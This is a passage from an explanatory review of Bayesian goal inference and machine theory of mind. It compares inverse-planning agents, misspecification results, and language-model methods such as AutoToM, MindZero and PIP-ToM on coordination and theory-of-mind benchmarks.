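| Every ten steps | 43 | 1,490 |
| When the partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |
| When a second language model advises it | 119 | 1,480 |

The rewards are similar, so the benefit here is fewer calls to the planner. But in the same kitchen with partners from the chopping and rice group, replanning every ten steps earned a reward of 515 with 15 replans, while BayesBeliefAgent earned 337 with about two.

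The surprise threshold involves the same trade-off as α. With plating and washing partners in the Open kitchen, lowering it from 0.04 to 0.02 cut the number of replans to 0.8 but raised the rate of failures to act from 0.17 to 0.23. Raising it to 0.06 led to 5.6 replans and a rate of failures to act of 0.19. The standard settings were the best of those tried in this kitchen. The agent also did best in this kitchen, so tuning may account for some of its advantage.

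### Where it fell short

The results for reward are more mixed than those for failure rate. This table shows the average reward for each of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group. TALENTS, GAMMA (a related method) and BP are reinforcement-learning agents trained in this version of the game. Goel and colleagues also use the name BP for the kind of agent that served as the partners. Hypothetical Minds is a language-model agent that writes down guesses about its partner's strategy and checks them against what the partner does.

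| Kitchen and partners' preferences | BayesBeliefAgent (GPT-4o) | ProAgent | Hypothetical Minds | TALENTS | GAMMA | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 | 732 | 608 | 1,212 | 1,189 | 1,625 |
| Open, chopping and rice | 337 | 388 | 369 | 398 | 360 | 484 |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 | 549 | 480 | 1,101 | 692 | 792 |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 | 313 | 388 | 1,019 | 1,124 | 927 |
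| Ring, chopping and rice | 231 | 161 | 188 | 935 | 649 | 622 |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 | 271 | 275 | 1,237 | 864 | 793 |
| Forced Coordination, plating and washing | 14 | 0 | 11 | 53 | 46 | 95 |
| Forced Coordination, chopping and rice | 9 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 64 | 84 |
| Forced Coordination, fetching ingredients | 18 | 9 | 0 | 38 | 54 | 76 |

BayesBeliefAgent had a higher average score than ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds in every kitchen, as Goel and colleagues report, but both of those agents beat it with chopping and rice partners in the Open kitchen. With GPT-5.2 as its planner, BayesBeliefAgent narrowly beat them with those partners, but it scored 0 with plating and washing partners in Forced Coordination, where Hypothetical Minds scored 11. Switching to GPT-5.2 improved scores in some settings and slightly lowered them in others.

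A reinforcement-learning agent came first in eight of the nine settings. BayesBeliefAgent clearly won the other, in the Open kitchen with partners who differed in how much they liked fetching ingredients. With plating and washing partners in the same kitchen, it beat TALENTS and GAMMA but came second to BP. The comparison isn't quite even, because the reinforcement-learning agents had trained in this game and the language models had not. Goel and colleagues think the language-model planner limits their agent. Better timing can't help much if the planner chooses a poor skill.

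This is clearest in Forced Coordination, where all the language-model agents scored close to zero and interruptions reduced the rate of failures to act by only 0.05, which could be chance. An agent that depends on its partner for every ingredient gains little from dropping one job if it can't do another.

Goel and colleagues also tested the agent with parts removed. With plating and washing partners in the Open kitchen, the full agent earned 1,533. It earned 1,405 when the planner no longer received the tracker's probabilities, and 1,190 when the planner received them but the tracker couldn't interrupt. So the tracker was more useful for deciding when to replan than as information for the planner. Most other settings showed the same order, but there were two reversals in the Ring kitchen. With chopping and rice partners, the agent did better without interruptions (264 against 231). With partners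 who preferred fetching ingredients, it did better without the tracker (607 against 506), although the scores without the tracker varied enormously.

Goel and colleagues compared the full agent with the version that couldn't interrupt. The full agent's reduction in failures to act was statistically reliable in five of the seven comparisons, but its gain in reward was reliable in only two settings, both in the Open kitchen. This is good evidence that interruptions made the agent act on its beliefs more often, but weaker evidence that this increased the team's reward.

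The partners were all fixed programs, not people. They switched between jobs as the cooking required, and the designers had put all of those jobs on the agent's list. Goel and colleagues leave partners who change strategy partway through, including human partners, to future work.

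## What goes wrong when people do not plan as the model assumes?

An agent can include a person's true goal among the candidates it considers and still misread her, because it is wrong about how she chooses actions to reach that goal. This mismatch is called misspecification.

The softmax rule allows for some mistakes, but it treats each one as an independent slip, with β setting how often slips happen. This suits someone who hesitates or takes a clumsy step. But people also make mistakes that follow a pattern. They may not know that an option exists, look only a few steps ahead, keep to an old route out of habit, or expect to be luckier than they are. These mistakes bias their choices in the same direction every time, which no value of β can represent.

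In the earlier example of the wall with a gap, going round suits someone who wants A and the gap suits someone who wants B. With β = 2, seeing a person go round once gives a probability of 0.98 that she wants A. But someone who wants B and doesn't know about the gap will also go round. Suppose the model assigns a 30% probability to the person not knowing, in which case she goes round whatever her goal. The likelihood of going round is then 0.7 × 0.982 + 0.3 = 0.987 if she wants A, and 0.7 × 0.018 + 0.3 = 0.313 if she wants B. The probability that she wants A falls from 0.98 to 0.76.

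Lowering β to about 0.58 would also give 0.76, so after one trip, modeling her behavior as noise or as ignorance gives the same result. The results differ greatly if she makes the same trip several times with the same goal. The table shows the probability of A.

| Model | One trip round | Two trips | Five trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, everyone knows about the gap | 0.98 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
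| β = 0.58, everyone knows about the gap | 0.76 | 0.91 | over 0.99 |
| β = 2, 30% chance she doesn't know | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Random slips average out over five trips, but a person who has never noticed the gap goes round every time. The calculation is the same if there is a 30% chance that she goes round from habit. An assistant that treats every mistake as random noise will therefore become more confident in the wrong goal the longer it watches.

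Under the third model, if the person wants B and has gone round, there is a 96% chance that she doesn't know about the gap, so the assistant could help by telling her about it. Bayesian theory of mind can represent a false belief like this one, but only if the designer thought to include it.

### How much damage the wrong model does

This damage is hard to measure with real people, because nobody has independent access to what they want. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people instead. They took the equation that a perfect planner uses to value each state and changed one part at a time, which gave them eight kinds of imperfect planner, including the softmax. For example, one looked only a few steps ahead, and another overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A robot then used Bayes' rule to infer each planner's rewards from its behaviour.

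When the robot assumed that every mistake was softmax noise, its inferences from watching a person were sometimes worse than its prior. In one grid, a small reward is nearby and a larger one is further away. A person who looks four steps ahead sees only the small reward and walks to it. The robot assumes that she considered both and concludes that the larger one can't be worth much more to her.

The robot could often avoid this by knowing the type of irrationality, even if it had the degree wrong. A robot that confused two forms of short-sightedness (planning only a fixed number of steps ahead and caring steadily less about later outcomes) also did better than one that assumed the person's errors were random noise.

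Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the softmax model tolerates in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the observer has seen enough to know the probability of every action in every state, so no mistake comes from a lack of data. If the observer has to learn how the person would rank all possible policies, the model tolerates only a wrong β. The softmax rule depends only on β multiplied by the action values, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged. With only a few observations, β still matters because it determines how confident the observer becomes.

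If the observer only needs to learn which policies are best, the softmax model works for a much wider range of mistakes. The person can make mistakes in almost any pattern, as long as the best action in each state is also her most likely one. Somebody who wants B but doesn't know about the gap doesn't meet even this weaker condition. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) covers errors of this kind, where the observer is wrong about which options a person has. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites it as showing that the results can be catastrophic.

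Neither standard is met if the model is wrong about what actions do, or about the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measured how far the inferred reward function can then be from the true one, on a scale where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way and 1 is the maximum. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more, and at that distance the two reward functions have almost nothing in common.

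These worst-case results prove that some reward functions lead to large errors, but not that such errors are common. Considering fewer possible goals can rule them out. For example, Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount rate does no harm if only a single transition earns any reward. A goal such as "reach B" nearly meets this condition, although Baker and colleagues' mazes also penalize every step. Inverse planning with a few possible destinations is therefore probably less prone to these errors than recovering an arbitrary reward function, provided that the true destination is on the list.

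### Why watching for longer may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from the way she plans. If they are right, an agent can't avoid making assumptions about how she plans just by learning this from her behaviour along with her goals.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the result, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know this policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Any reward function still fits, because some planner would turn it into exactly this behaviour. The person at the wall might be any of the following:

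- She wants to reach A and plans well.
- She wants to stay away from A, and always picks the worst action for her purpose.
- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever her goal.
- She thinks one step ahead, and all she wants at each moment is to do what she is doing.

All four people would act the same way in every situation, so we cannot tell them apart by observing them further. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever a robot then does on the person's behalf, some reward function makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

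Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both R and p. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The last two on the list need little more than that, since each consists of her policy plus a few lines of code, so they are among the simplest possible. The second is the first with the signs reversed in both the planner and the reward, so the sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

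Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the last two explanations, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They don't prove that it is more complicated, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. The result about opposite rewards holds without this claim.

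### What else an agent can use

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and recommend building such "normative assumptions" into machines.

Inverse planning already makes several such assumptions. Setting β above zero makes better actions more likely, which rules out a person who always picks the worst one. Limiting the possible goals to a list of destinations rules out a person who only wants to do what she is already doing. The argument therefore mostly explains where inverse planning's conclusions come from, rather than counting against the method. However, if an engineer gets an assumption wrong, the person's behaviour may not reveal it.

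What people say is also evidence of their goals, but the agent has to assume that they usually mean it. Speech is behaviour too, and somebody who always picked the worst action might also say the opposite of what she meant. The assumption seems fairly safe among colleagues. Even so, an agent that is too confident in its model of behaviour will also learn too little from what people tell it. Suppose people name their true goal 95% of the time, and the person who went round the wall says that she is going to B. The model that allows for ignorance of the gap raises the probability of B from 0.24 to 0.86. The model that doesn't allow for it raises the probability only from 0.02 to 0.26, so the assistant would still believe that she wanted A.

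Some teammates may not need to know the person's goal. The four explanations predict the same actions, so a robot that only has to stay out of the person's way could use any of them. This argument is weaker for a robot that is supposed to help, because the first two explanations call for opposite kinds of help.

Prediction from past behaviour is also less reliable in new situations. A real AI agent sees only a sample of what a person does, and its predictions beyond that sample depend on how it explains that behaviour. For example, the person who wants A and the person who hasn't noticed the gap take the same route until somebody puts up a sign pointing to the gap. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, assuming that a model of the world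 guides the agent's choices.

### Mistakes can be informative

Irrational behaviour can be easier to interpret than rational behaviour. When Chan and colleagues told a robot which kind of irrational planner it was watching, it often learned more than it could from a perfectly rational one. In their small random decision problems, this happened for every kind of planner with the right degree of irrationality, except the kind that weighed losses differently from gains.

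One example is a driver merging into a lane of traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead slips in between two cars however much she cares about speed, so her behaviour reveals almost nothing about how much she cares. A driver who plans less far ahead tries to overtake by going off the road if she cares a lot about speed, and merges normally if she cares less. With four possible sets of preferences, the robot removed about half of its uncertainty about the driver's preferences by watching one who planned three steps ahead, but almost none by watching one who planned seven steps ahead.

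Random slips can help for a similar reason. A golfer who always chooses the driver shows that she thinks it is the better club, but not by how much. If she chooses it 73% of the time and her β is 1, the observer can work out that she expects it to save one stroke. The observer must know β to do this, and the larger gains in these simulations also depended on giving the robot the right model.

### People who plan a little at a time

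Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, replace the softmax with a more realistic source of mistakes. They assume that people act sensibly on their plans but don't plan very far. The model of the person works as follows:

1. She draws a random search budget, which limits how many future states she can consider. Very short and very long searches are unlikely.
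2. She searches for a route to her goal, usually exploring the states that look most promising. A state looks promising if it takes little effort to reach and seems close to the goal.
3. When the budget runs out, she settles on a partial plan that leads to the last state she chose.
4. She follows this plan until it ends or something unexpected happens, and then plans again.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly used a maze of doors, keys and gems like the one in the CLIPS tests, in which each key works only once. In one example, a player uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to the blue gem, without realising that she needed to collect two other keys first. She can no longer reach the gem. An observer who assumes that people choose only plans that work would have to rule out the blue gem as her goal. The new model infers that goal when she opens the door, because a player who wanted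 the blue gem but didn't think far ahead would open it too.

In another example, the player picks up a key, walks on, and then turns back for a second key. Under the softmax model, the yellow gem is still the most likely goal, because a person is fairly likely to undo her own steps by chance. In the new model, people rarely turn round without a plan that requires it, so turning back is strong evidence for the blue gem, which is behind two doors.

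Sequential inverse plan search (SIPS) infers the player's goal. It keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After each move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It extends a plan only when the player reaches the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance. If most of the weight falls on a few guesses, it copies those and drops the rest. It can also bring back a goal it dropped earlier, or rework a plan from the point where the player departed from it.

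Eight people watched ten games, six of which included a poor or failed plan, and judged the player's goal every six steps. Their average judgements correlated more strongly with SIPS (0.89) than with the softmax model (0.51). In the game where the player turned back, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. This was a small pilot study, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the games to show unusual behaviour.

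SIPS was also tested on 150 games played by five people whose goals were known. Three-quarters of the way through a game, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a game of spelling words with blocks, which had five. For simulated players who planned exactly as SIPS assumed, the figures were 73% in the maze and 87% in the spelling game. So SIPS seems able to infer people's goals even when they don't plan exactly as it assumes, at least in these two games.

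*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* includes people who plan too little, confuse their goal with something similar, or slip while carrying out a sound plan. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies the approach to robots that learn from demonstrations. It represents the demonstrator's intention as a short computer program and allows for imperfect planning of both the order of the steps and the path of each movement.

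### Estimating the flaws

SIPS uses the same settings for everyone, but people differ in how far ahead they plan and what they overlook. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to infer what a driver tends to ignore. The simulated driver attends to a few objects, chosen partly for their usefulness and partly from bias, and then plans as if nothing else existed. A driver who ignores ice, for example, will cross an icy patch without allowing for a skid.

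Researchers gave a standard method the true rewards and used it to fit a driver's crossings of two icy patches by adjusting the discount rate, a rate of random actions, an extra reward for driving on ice, and β. The fitted model still did not reproduce the behaviour. The original driver crossed the two patches about equally often, whereas the driver in the fitted model crossed the first, mostly avoided the second and sometimes never arrived.

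With the correct type of model, Banerjee and colleagues could recover most of the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers. The exception was a bias about parked cars, because hitting one is so bad that drivers tend to pay attention to them whatever their bias. The method also worked with simulated drivers in ten scenes from real traffic, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving from each. But it only works if the driver's rewards are known, and Banerjee and colleagues haven't yet tried it on people.

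*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) estimates rewards and planning depth together from recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The method learns one set of rewards and several planners. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and roughly estimates the rest. The method then learns which planners best match people's choices in each situation. The table shows how often people took the action each method rated most likely, in episodes kept out of training.

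| | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One planning depth for everyone | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Depth varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Imitation, with no rewards | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Limiting how far ahead the modelled person plans improved the predictions, and letting that depth vary improved them further. Imitation still predicted best, which supports the view that an agent can predict behaviour in a task it has already seen without inferring the person's goals.

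Unlike imitation, inferring rewards seems to distinguish what people want from what they do while they wait for a car to pass. In the road-crossing task, the inferred reward was higher for stepping forward than for standing still in all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues compared, although people more often stood still in six of them. However, the rewards differed from those of the standard method little more than two training runs of the same method differed from each other. The better model of planning mainly improved the predictions, and nobody can check either set of rewards against what the participants wanted. Estimates of how each driver's planning depth changed near other cars also varied a lot between training runs, so an agent shouldn't yet rely on them to judge how far ahead a particular person is planning.

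## Can the inference be made fast enough, and what do language models add?

A model of people that allows for ignorance, habits and limited planning is more realistic but requires more calculation. A robot helping in a kitchen has to finish that calculation before the cook reaches the sink.

### Where the cost comes from

Inverse planning solves a planning problem for each hypothesis, so the total computation is roughly the number of hypotheses multiplied by the computation needed to make one plan. Both factors can grow very quickly.

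*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small grid world where a person wants to put two of eight coloured objects side by side. The objects make 28 pairs, so the observer has 28 possible goals to consider. If she couldn't see the whole grid and could start with any of ten beliefs about it, there would be 280 combinations of goal and belief. If she also chose her moves by modelling a partner, who could have any of 280 combinations himself, the observer would have to consider both people's combinations together.

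| What the observer has to work out | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Her goal | 28 |
| Her goal and her starting belief | 280 |
| The same, plus her model of her partner | 78,400 |
| The same, plus her partner's model of her | about 22 million |

Two people who ignored each other would be much cheaper to model, because the observer could treat them separately and solve only 560 problems.

Each plan can also require a lot of computation. The grid has 100 squares, so a planner that prepared for every possible arrangement of the eight objects would have to consider about 7.5 × 10¹⁵ arrangements, not counting the person's possible positions.

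A household has far more possible goals than the grid. In the simulated home that Zhang, Lu and colleagues also use, a goal specifies how many objects of each of 11 kinds to move and which of five places to take them to. Allowing up to three objects of each kind gives about 21 million possible goals.

### Planning less and considering fewer goals

One way to reduce computation is to plan only near the current state. The person in the grid has seven possible actions, so looking four steps ahead means checking at most 2,401 sequences. The planner then needs a rough estimate of what remains after the fourth step, such as the distance to the goal, and a poor estimate can make a sensible move look foolish. Sequential inverse plan search reduces computation further by extending a plan only when the person reaches the end of it.

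Another way to reduce computation is to sample a few hypotheses instead of scoring them all. The result approaches the exact posterior as the number of samples grows, but a small sample may not include the true goal. If each sample has a 5% chance of being the true goal, ten samples will miss it 60% of the time and 50 will miss it 8% of the time. The observer therefore has to keep adding new hypotheses as it watches.

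The remaining way to speed up inference is to do most of the computation in advance, by training a neural network. This approach began with *Machine Theory of Mind*, which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues published in 2018. Their network, ToMnet, replaced hand-built models of planning with a predictor trained directly on behaviour. According to *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), ToMnet generalises from one agent to another. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, describes its method as meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many agents so that it can quickly learn about a new one.

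A trained network answers quickly, but Gelpí and colleagues warn that networks can pass theory-of-mind tasks by shortcuts, meaning patterns in the training data that have little to do with anyone's goals. It is safer to have the network propose a few goals and a planner check them. A bad proposal then wastes some time but doesn't go straight into the answer.

### Using a language model to judge actions

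Language models can do different parts of the calculation. In the most limited use, they estimate how likely an action is given a goal and a belief, which otherwise requires solving a planning problem.

In 2024, Chuanyang Jin and colleagues published a test, MMToM-QA, and a method of this kind, BIP-ALM. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The test has 600 two-choice questions based on 134 videos of people looking for things in simulated homes. Half are about what the person believes and half about what the person wants. For example, if Mary is looking for a bowl and walks towards the kitchen, does she think there is a bowl in there? In BIP-ALM, the designers specify the possible states, beliefs and goals by hand, as for any POMDP, and a language model helps to estimate the likelihoods. CLIPS similarly uses a language model to score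 a person's sentences.

The hypothesis space, the prior and the multiplication of prior by likelihood are still Bayesian, but the likelihood is no longer derived from planning. Unlike the softmax rule, a language model's scoring doesn't guarantee that better actions are more probable or that the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one.

This can cause errors even when each score looks reasonable. Some later methods get their scores by asking the language model a question with two possible answers, such as whether an action is likely. Suppose a person is equally likely to take any of three actions, whether she wants A or B. Her actions are then no evidence about her goal. But if the model gives "likely" a probability of 0.9 whenever the goal is A and 0.6 whenever it is B, every action raises the estimated probability of A, which goes from 0.50 to 0.88 after five actions.

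### Building with a hidden target

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tried this approach on a robot arm that builds things with people. The task comes from the game La Boca. The person and the robot look at a 4 × 4 × 4 workspace from opposite sides and take turns placing or removing coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their side. They succeed when the structure matches both pictures and uses all nine pieces.

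A standard Bayesian observer would have to plan the construction separately for each picture that the person might have. Nine pieces can go down in 362,880 different orders, even before anyone decides where to put them. The robot uses language models instead:

1. For each possible picture, a language model predicts what a person who had that picture might do.
2. It compares these predictions with what the person has actually done and scores the match.
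3. The robot uses the scores as likelihoods in Bayes' rule and updates the probability of each picture.
4. A language model uses these probabilities, the robot's own picture and the conversation so far to choose an intermediate goal and then a move.
5. An ordinary program checks that the piece is available, fits in the space and has something under it. If the move fails, the program explains why, and the language model tries again.

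The program guarantees that the robot's moves are physically possible, but the inference has no such check. The predicted moves may be poor ones for that picture, and the scores may not behave like probabilities. The language model also takes the person's whole history as input each time. If the robot multiplies the resulting score by a belief that already includes her earlier moves, it counts those moves twice and becomes too confident. Mangalindan and colleagues leave better-calibrated probabilities to future work.

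Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot in random order. The first used the full method. The second had the same planner and conversation but did not estimate the person's picture. These two versions ran on GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model chosen for its speed and low price. The third was trained by reinforcement learning with another learning agent on many pairs of pictures. Before the experiment, the participants averaged 68.6 on a trust questionnaire.

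| | Average steps | People who finished | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The other four people got frustrated with the reinforcement-learning robot and gave up after 8 to 14 steps, so its figure of 10.2 steps isn't the number of steps needed to finish the task.

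The first two rows test the inference, since those versions differed only in whether they used it. It saved 1.2 steps on average, which is encouraging but could easily be chance with five people. It also had little opportunity to help. The robot considered only four pictures, one of which was a decoy that nobody received, and it updated their probabilities only every second step. The average probability of the right picture started at 0.25 and rose after each update, but a typical game had just two updates.

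Mangalindan and colleagues also ran ten simulated games for each of three pairings, with a limit of 15 steps. Two reinforcement-learning agents always succeeded, in 5 steps. A reinforcement-learning agent paired with a language-model planner never succeeded, so the learning agents had evidently become good at working only with each other. Two language-model planners succeeded only 60% of the time, whereas people paired with a language-model robot always finished, so the people were probably doing much of the coordinating.

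### Using a language model to build the model

In the building study, the designers decided which pictures were possible and what the robot needed to infer. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) leaves these decisions to a language model as well. It takes a written story and a question, and puts the events in order. It starts with the simplest model that might answer the question, using only the latest event. The language model suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, such as a belief or a goal, and estimates each probability the calculation needs. AutoToM then combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule.

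If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM makes the model bigger. It scores each model by:

utility = −(entropy of the answer) − (a small penalty for each hidden variable)

In one of its stories, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in an anniversary bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model includes the roses, what she observed and what she believes, but not what she does, and it gives both answers a probability of 0.50. The entropy is therefore 0.693 and the penalty is 0.04, which gives a utility of −0.733. This is below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM adds her goal and her action. People don't usually make anniversary bouquets out of roses they think are ruined, so her action is evidence that she believes they are fresh. When adding variables isn't enough, AutoToM brings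 in an earlier event.

It also discards unlikely hypotheses early. Without this step, it was about as accurate but used 53% more tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes.

AutoToM still multiplies priors and likelihoods, and it can handle beliefs about beliefs. But it prefers the model that gives the most certain answer, which isn't a Bayesian way to choose, so it can select a wrong model whose answer is highly certain. Baker and colleagues instead compared their models by how probable each one made the observed paths. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, or overlooks a relevant variable.

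*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) keeps more of the original method. A language model writes a symbolic description of the scene and of the person as a rational agent, and a separate Bayesian program does the inference. The conclusions follow from the description, though the description itself may be wrong. The same paper reports that AutoToM worked badly with pictures because the language models that described them for it left things out or made mistakes.

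Hypothetical Minds, the 2024 agent that BayesBeliefAgent competed against in the kitchen, departs further from Bayesian theory of mind. It keeps guesses about a partner's strategy if they predict her behaviour well, which resembles Bayesian updating. But as Zhang, Jin and colleagues point out, it doesn't infer separate mental variables. It therefore can't tell a partner who dislikes chopping from one who doesn't know where the knife is.

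### Leaving out the explicit inference

The simplest option is to describe the situation to a language model and ask what the person wants. This is usually fast and needs no list of goals, but nothing ensures that the model's answers are consistent with each other. It might predict that someone who wants tea would fill the kettle, but then infer from a description of someone filling a kettle that she wants juice.

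*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tests for this kind of inconsistency. It has the model predict actions from beliefs and desires, uses Bayes' rule to calculate which beliefs and desires those predictions imply for a given action, and compares these with the ones the model infers when asked directly. A more lenient version only checks whether the model, given the belief or desire it inferred from an action, would predict that action. GPT-4o did poorly. It is an old model, but the test would work just as well on a new one.

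MindZero tries to keep the consistency while dropping the calculation. It trains a small language model to watch a person and list a few possible goals, with a probability qᵢ for each. During training, a planner or a larger language model estimates how probable the person's actions are under each goal. The small model's reward is:

reward = Σ qᵢ log[P(actions | goalᵢ) × P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

The first sum favours goals that explain the actions well. The remaining term, the entropy of the model's probabilities, discourages the model from becoming certain too soon. Suppose the prior multiplied by the likelihood is 0.08 for goal A and 0.02 for goal B. Bayes' rule then gives A a probability of 0.80. If the model also gives A 0.80, its reward is −2.30. If it gives A either 1.00 or 0.50, its reward is −2.53. The reward is highest when the model's probabilities match the posterior, so training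 doesn't require knowing what the person wanted.

Once trained, the model answers in one step. Bayesian inference is used only during training, so the model's answers may no longer match the posterior in an unfamiliar room.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues used the trained models to guide a helper in the simulated household. They measured speedup as how much longer the person took alone than with help. A model with 4 billion parameters gave a speedup of 19.1% after MindZero training, compared with 2.3% before training, 9.4% for GPT-5.2 and 17.7% for Gemini-3-Flash. The speedup fell to 5.2% without the entropy term, and to 10.3% when the model could name only one goal at a time. Twelve students then played the person's part. Their speedup was 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash, a difference that could be due to chance. The untrained model gave them a speedup of 2.6% and slowed them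 down on two of the four tasks.

In the grid world, large models didn't help. Their guesses about the goal changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. MindZero gave speedups of 23% and 24.5%, but only its instructions included the fact that the person goes to the nearer object first. Zhang, Lu and colleagues left AutoToM out of all these helping tests because it was too slow.

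### Explicit inference against strong reasoning models

When AutoToM first appeared, explicit inference was far more accurate than asking a language model directly. AutoToM with GPT-4o answered 75.5% of the MMToM-QA questions correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4o alone. Newer models have closed much of that gap. Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared the two approaches again on MMToM-QA and on two-choice questions about the grid, where guessing scores 50%.

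| Percentage correct | Household (MMToM-QA) | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| AutoToM with GPT-5.2 | 76.5 | 57.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| AutoToM with Gemini-3-Flash | 80.2 | 47.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 60.8 | 83.7 |
| MindZero (best small model) | 77.8 | 95.0 |

AutoToM scored highest in the household, but its 3-point lead over GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning could be due to chance. In the grid, Gemini-3-Pro did far better than any version of AutoToM. AutoToM can't take images, so it had to work from a text map, which may explain some of the difference. MindZero did well in both environments, but unlike the others, it had been trained in them. It also needed very little computation. In the grid, AutoToM with the same small model used nearly 100 times as much computation per question as MindZero and did no better than guessing.

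Liao and colleagues published the newest direct comparison in October 2026. Their method, PIP-ToM, uses a Bayesian calculation like AutoToM's and adds a record of what each character has seen, heard and done. It raises or lowers the scores in the calculation depending on whether the evidence in that record supports or contradicts each possible answer. They also used MuMA-ToM, a set of questions about scenes with more than one person, and Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs nested up to four deep.

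| Percentage correct | GPT-5.4 alone | AutoToM with GPT-4o | PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a person believes (MMToM-QA) | 98.0 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 97.5 |
| What a person wants (MMToM-QA) | 49.7 | 69.3 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| What a person believes (MuMA-ToM) | 89.7 | 88.3 | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Whether she is helping or hindering (MuMA-ToM) | 84.7 | 77.0 | 89.0 | 94.4 |
| What she thinks somebody else wants (MuMA-ToM) | 82.0 | 79.0 | 96.7 | 87.1 |
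| Nested beliefs (Hi-ToM) | 87.0 | 72.5 | 95.5 | – |

GPT-5.4 alone outperformed AutoToM on every kind of question except those about what a person wants, but AutoToM was running on a much older model. When AutoToM also used GPT-5.4, its explicit inference scored higher on all six kinds of question. Its lead was largest for goals, where GPT-5.4 alone did no better than guessing, and smallest for simple beliefs, where there was little room to improve.

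Results from another model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, help explain the trouble with identifying goals. When a person had just learned something that changed her belief, the model identified her goal only 2.7% of the time on its own, compared with 98.7% with PIP-ToM. Guessing would score 50%, so the model must have either made the same mistake nearly every time or interpreted the question differently from how it was intended. When the person had a false belief, the model did slightly better without PIP-ToM (90.7% against 88.0%).

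PIP-ToM's advantage comes partly from Bayes' rule and partly from its designers, who set the strength of each kind of evidence by hand and adapted the method to each kind of question. Liao and colleagues also caution that its scores aren't necessarily calibrated probabilities, so an assistant that needs to know whether it is 75% or 95% sure before fetching a key can't use them directly.

The separate records were also important, because Bayes' rule doesn't prevent a model from using evidence that the person never had. In a test using GPT-4o, an object moved either in front of a character or while the character was away. PIP-ToM got the character's belief right 98.5% of the time, while AutoToM scored 57.5%, about the same as GPT-4o alone. When Liao and colleagues removed the records, PIP-ToM got only 22% of the unseen moves right, and every wrong answer was the object's real location.

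### Do current models act on what others know?

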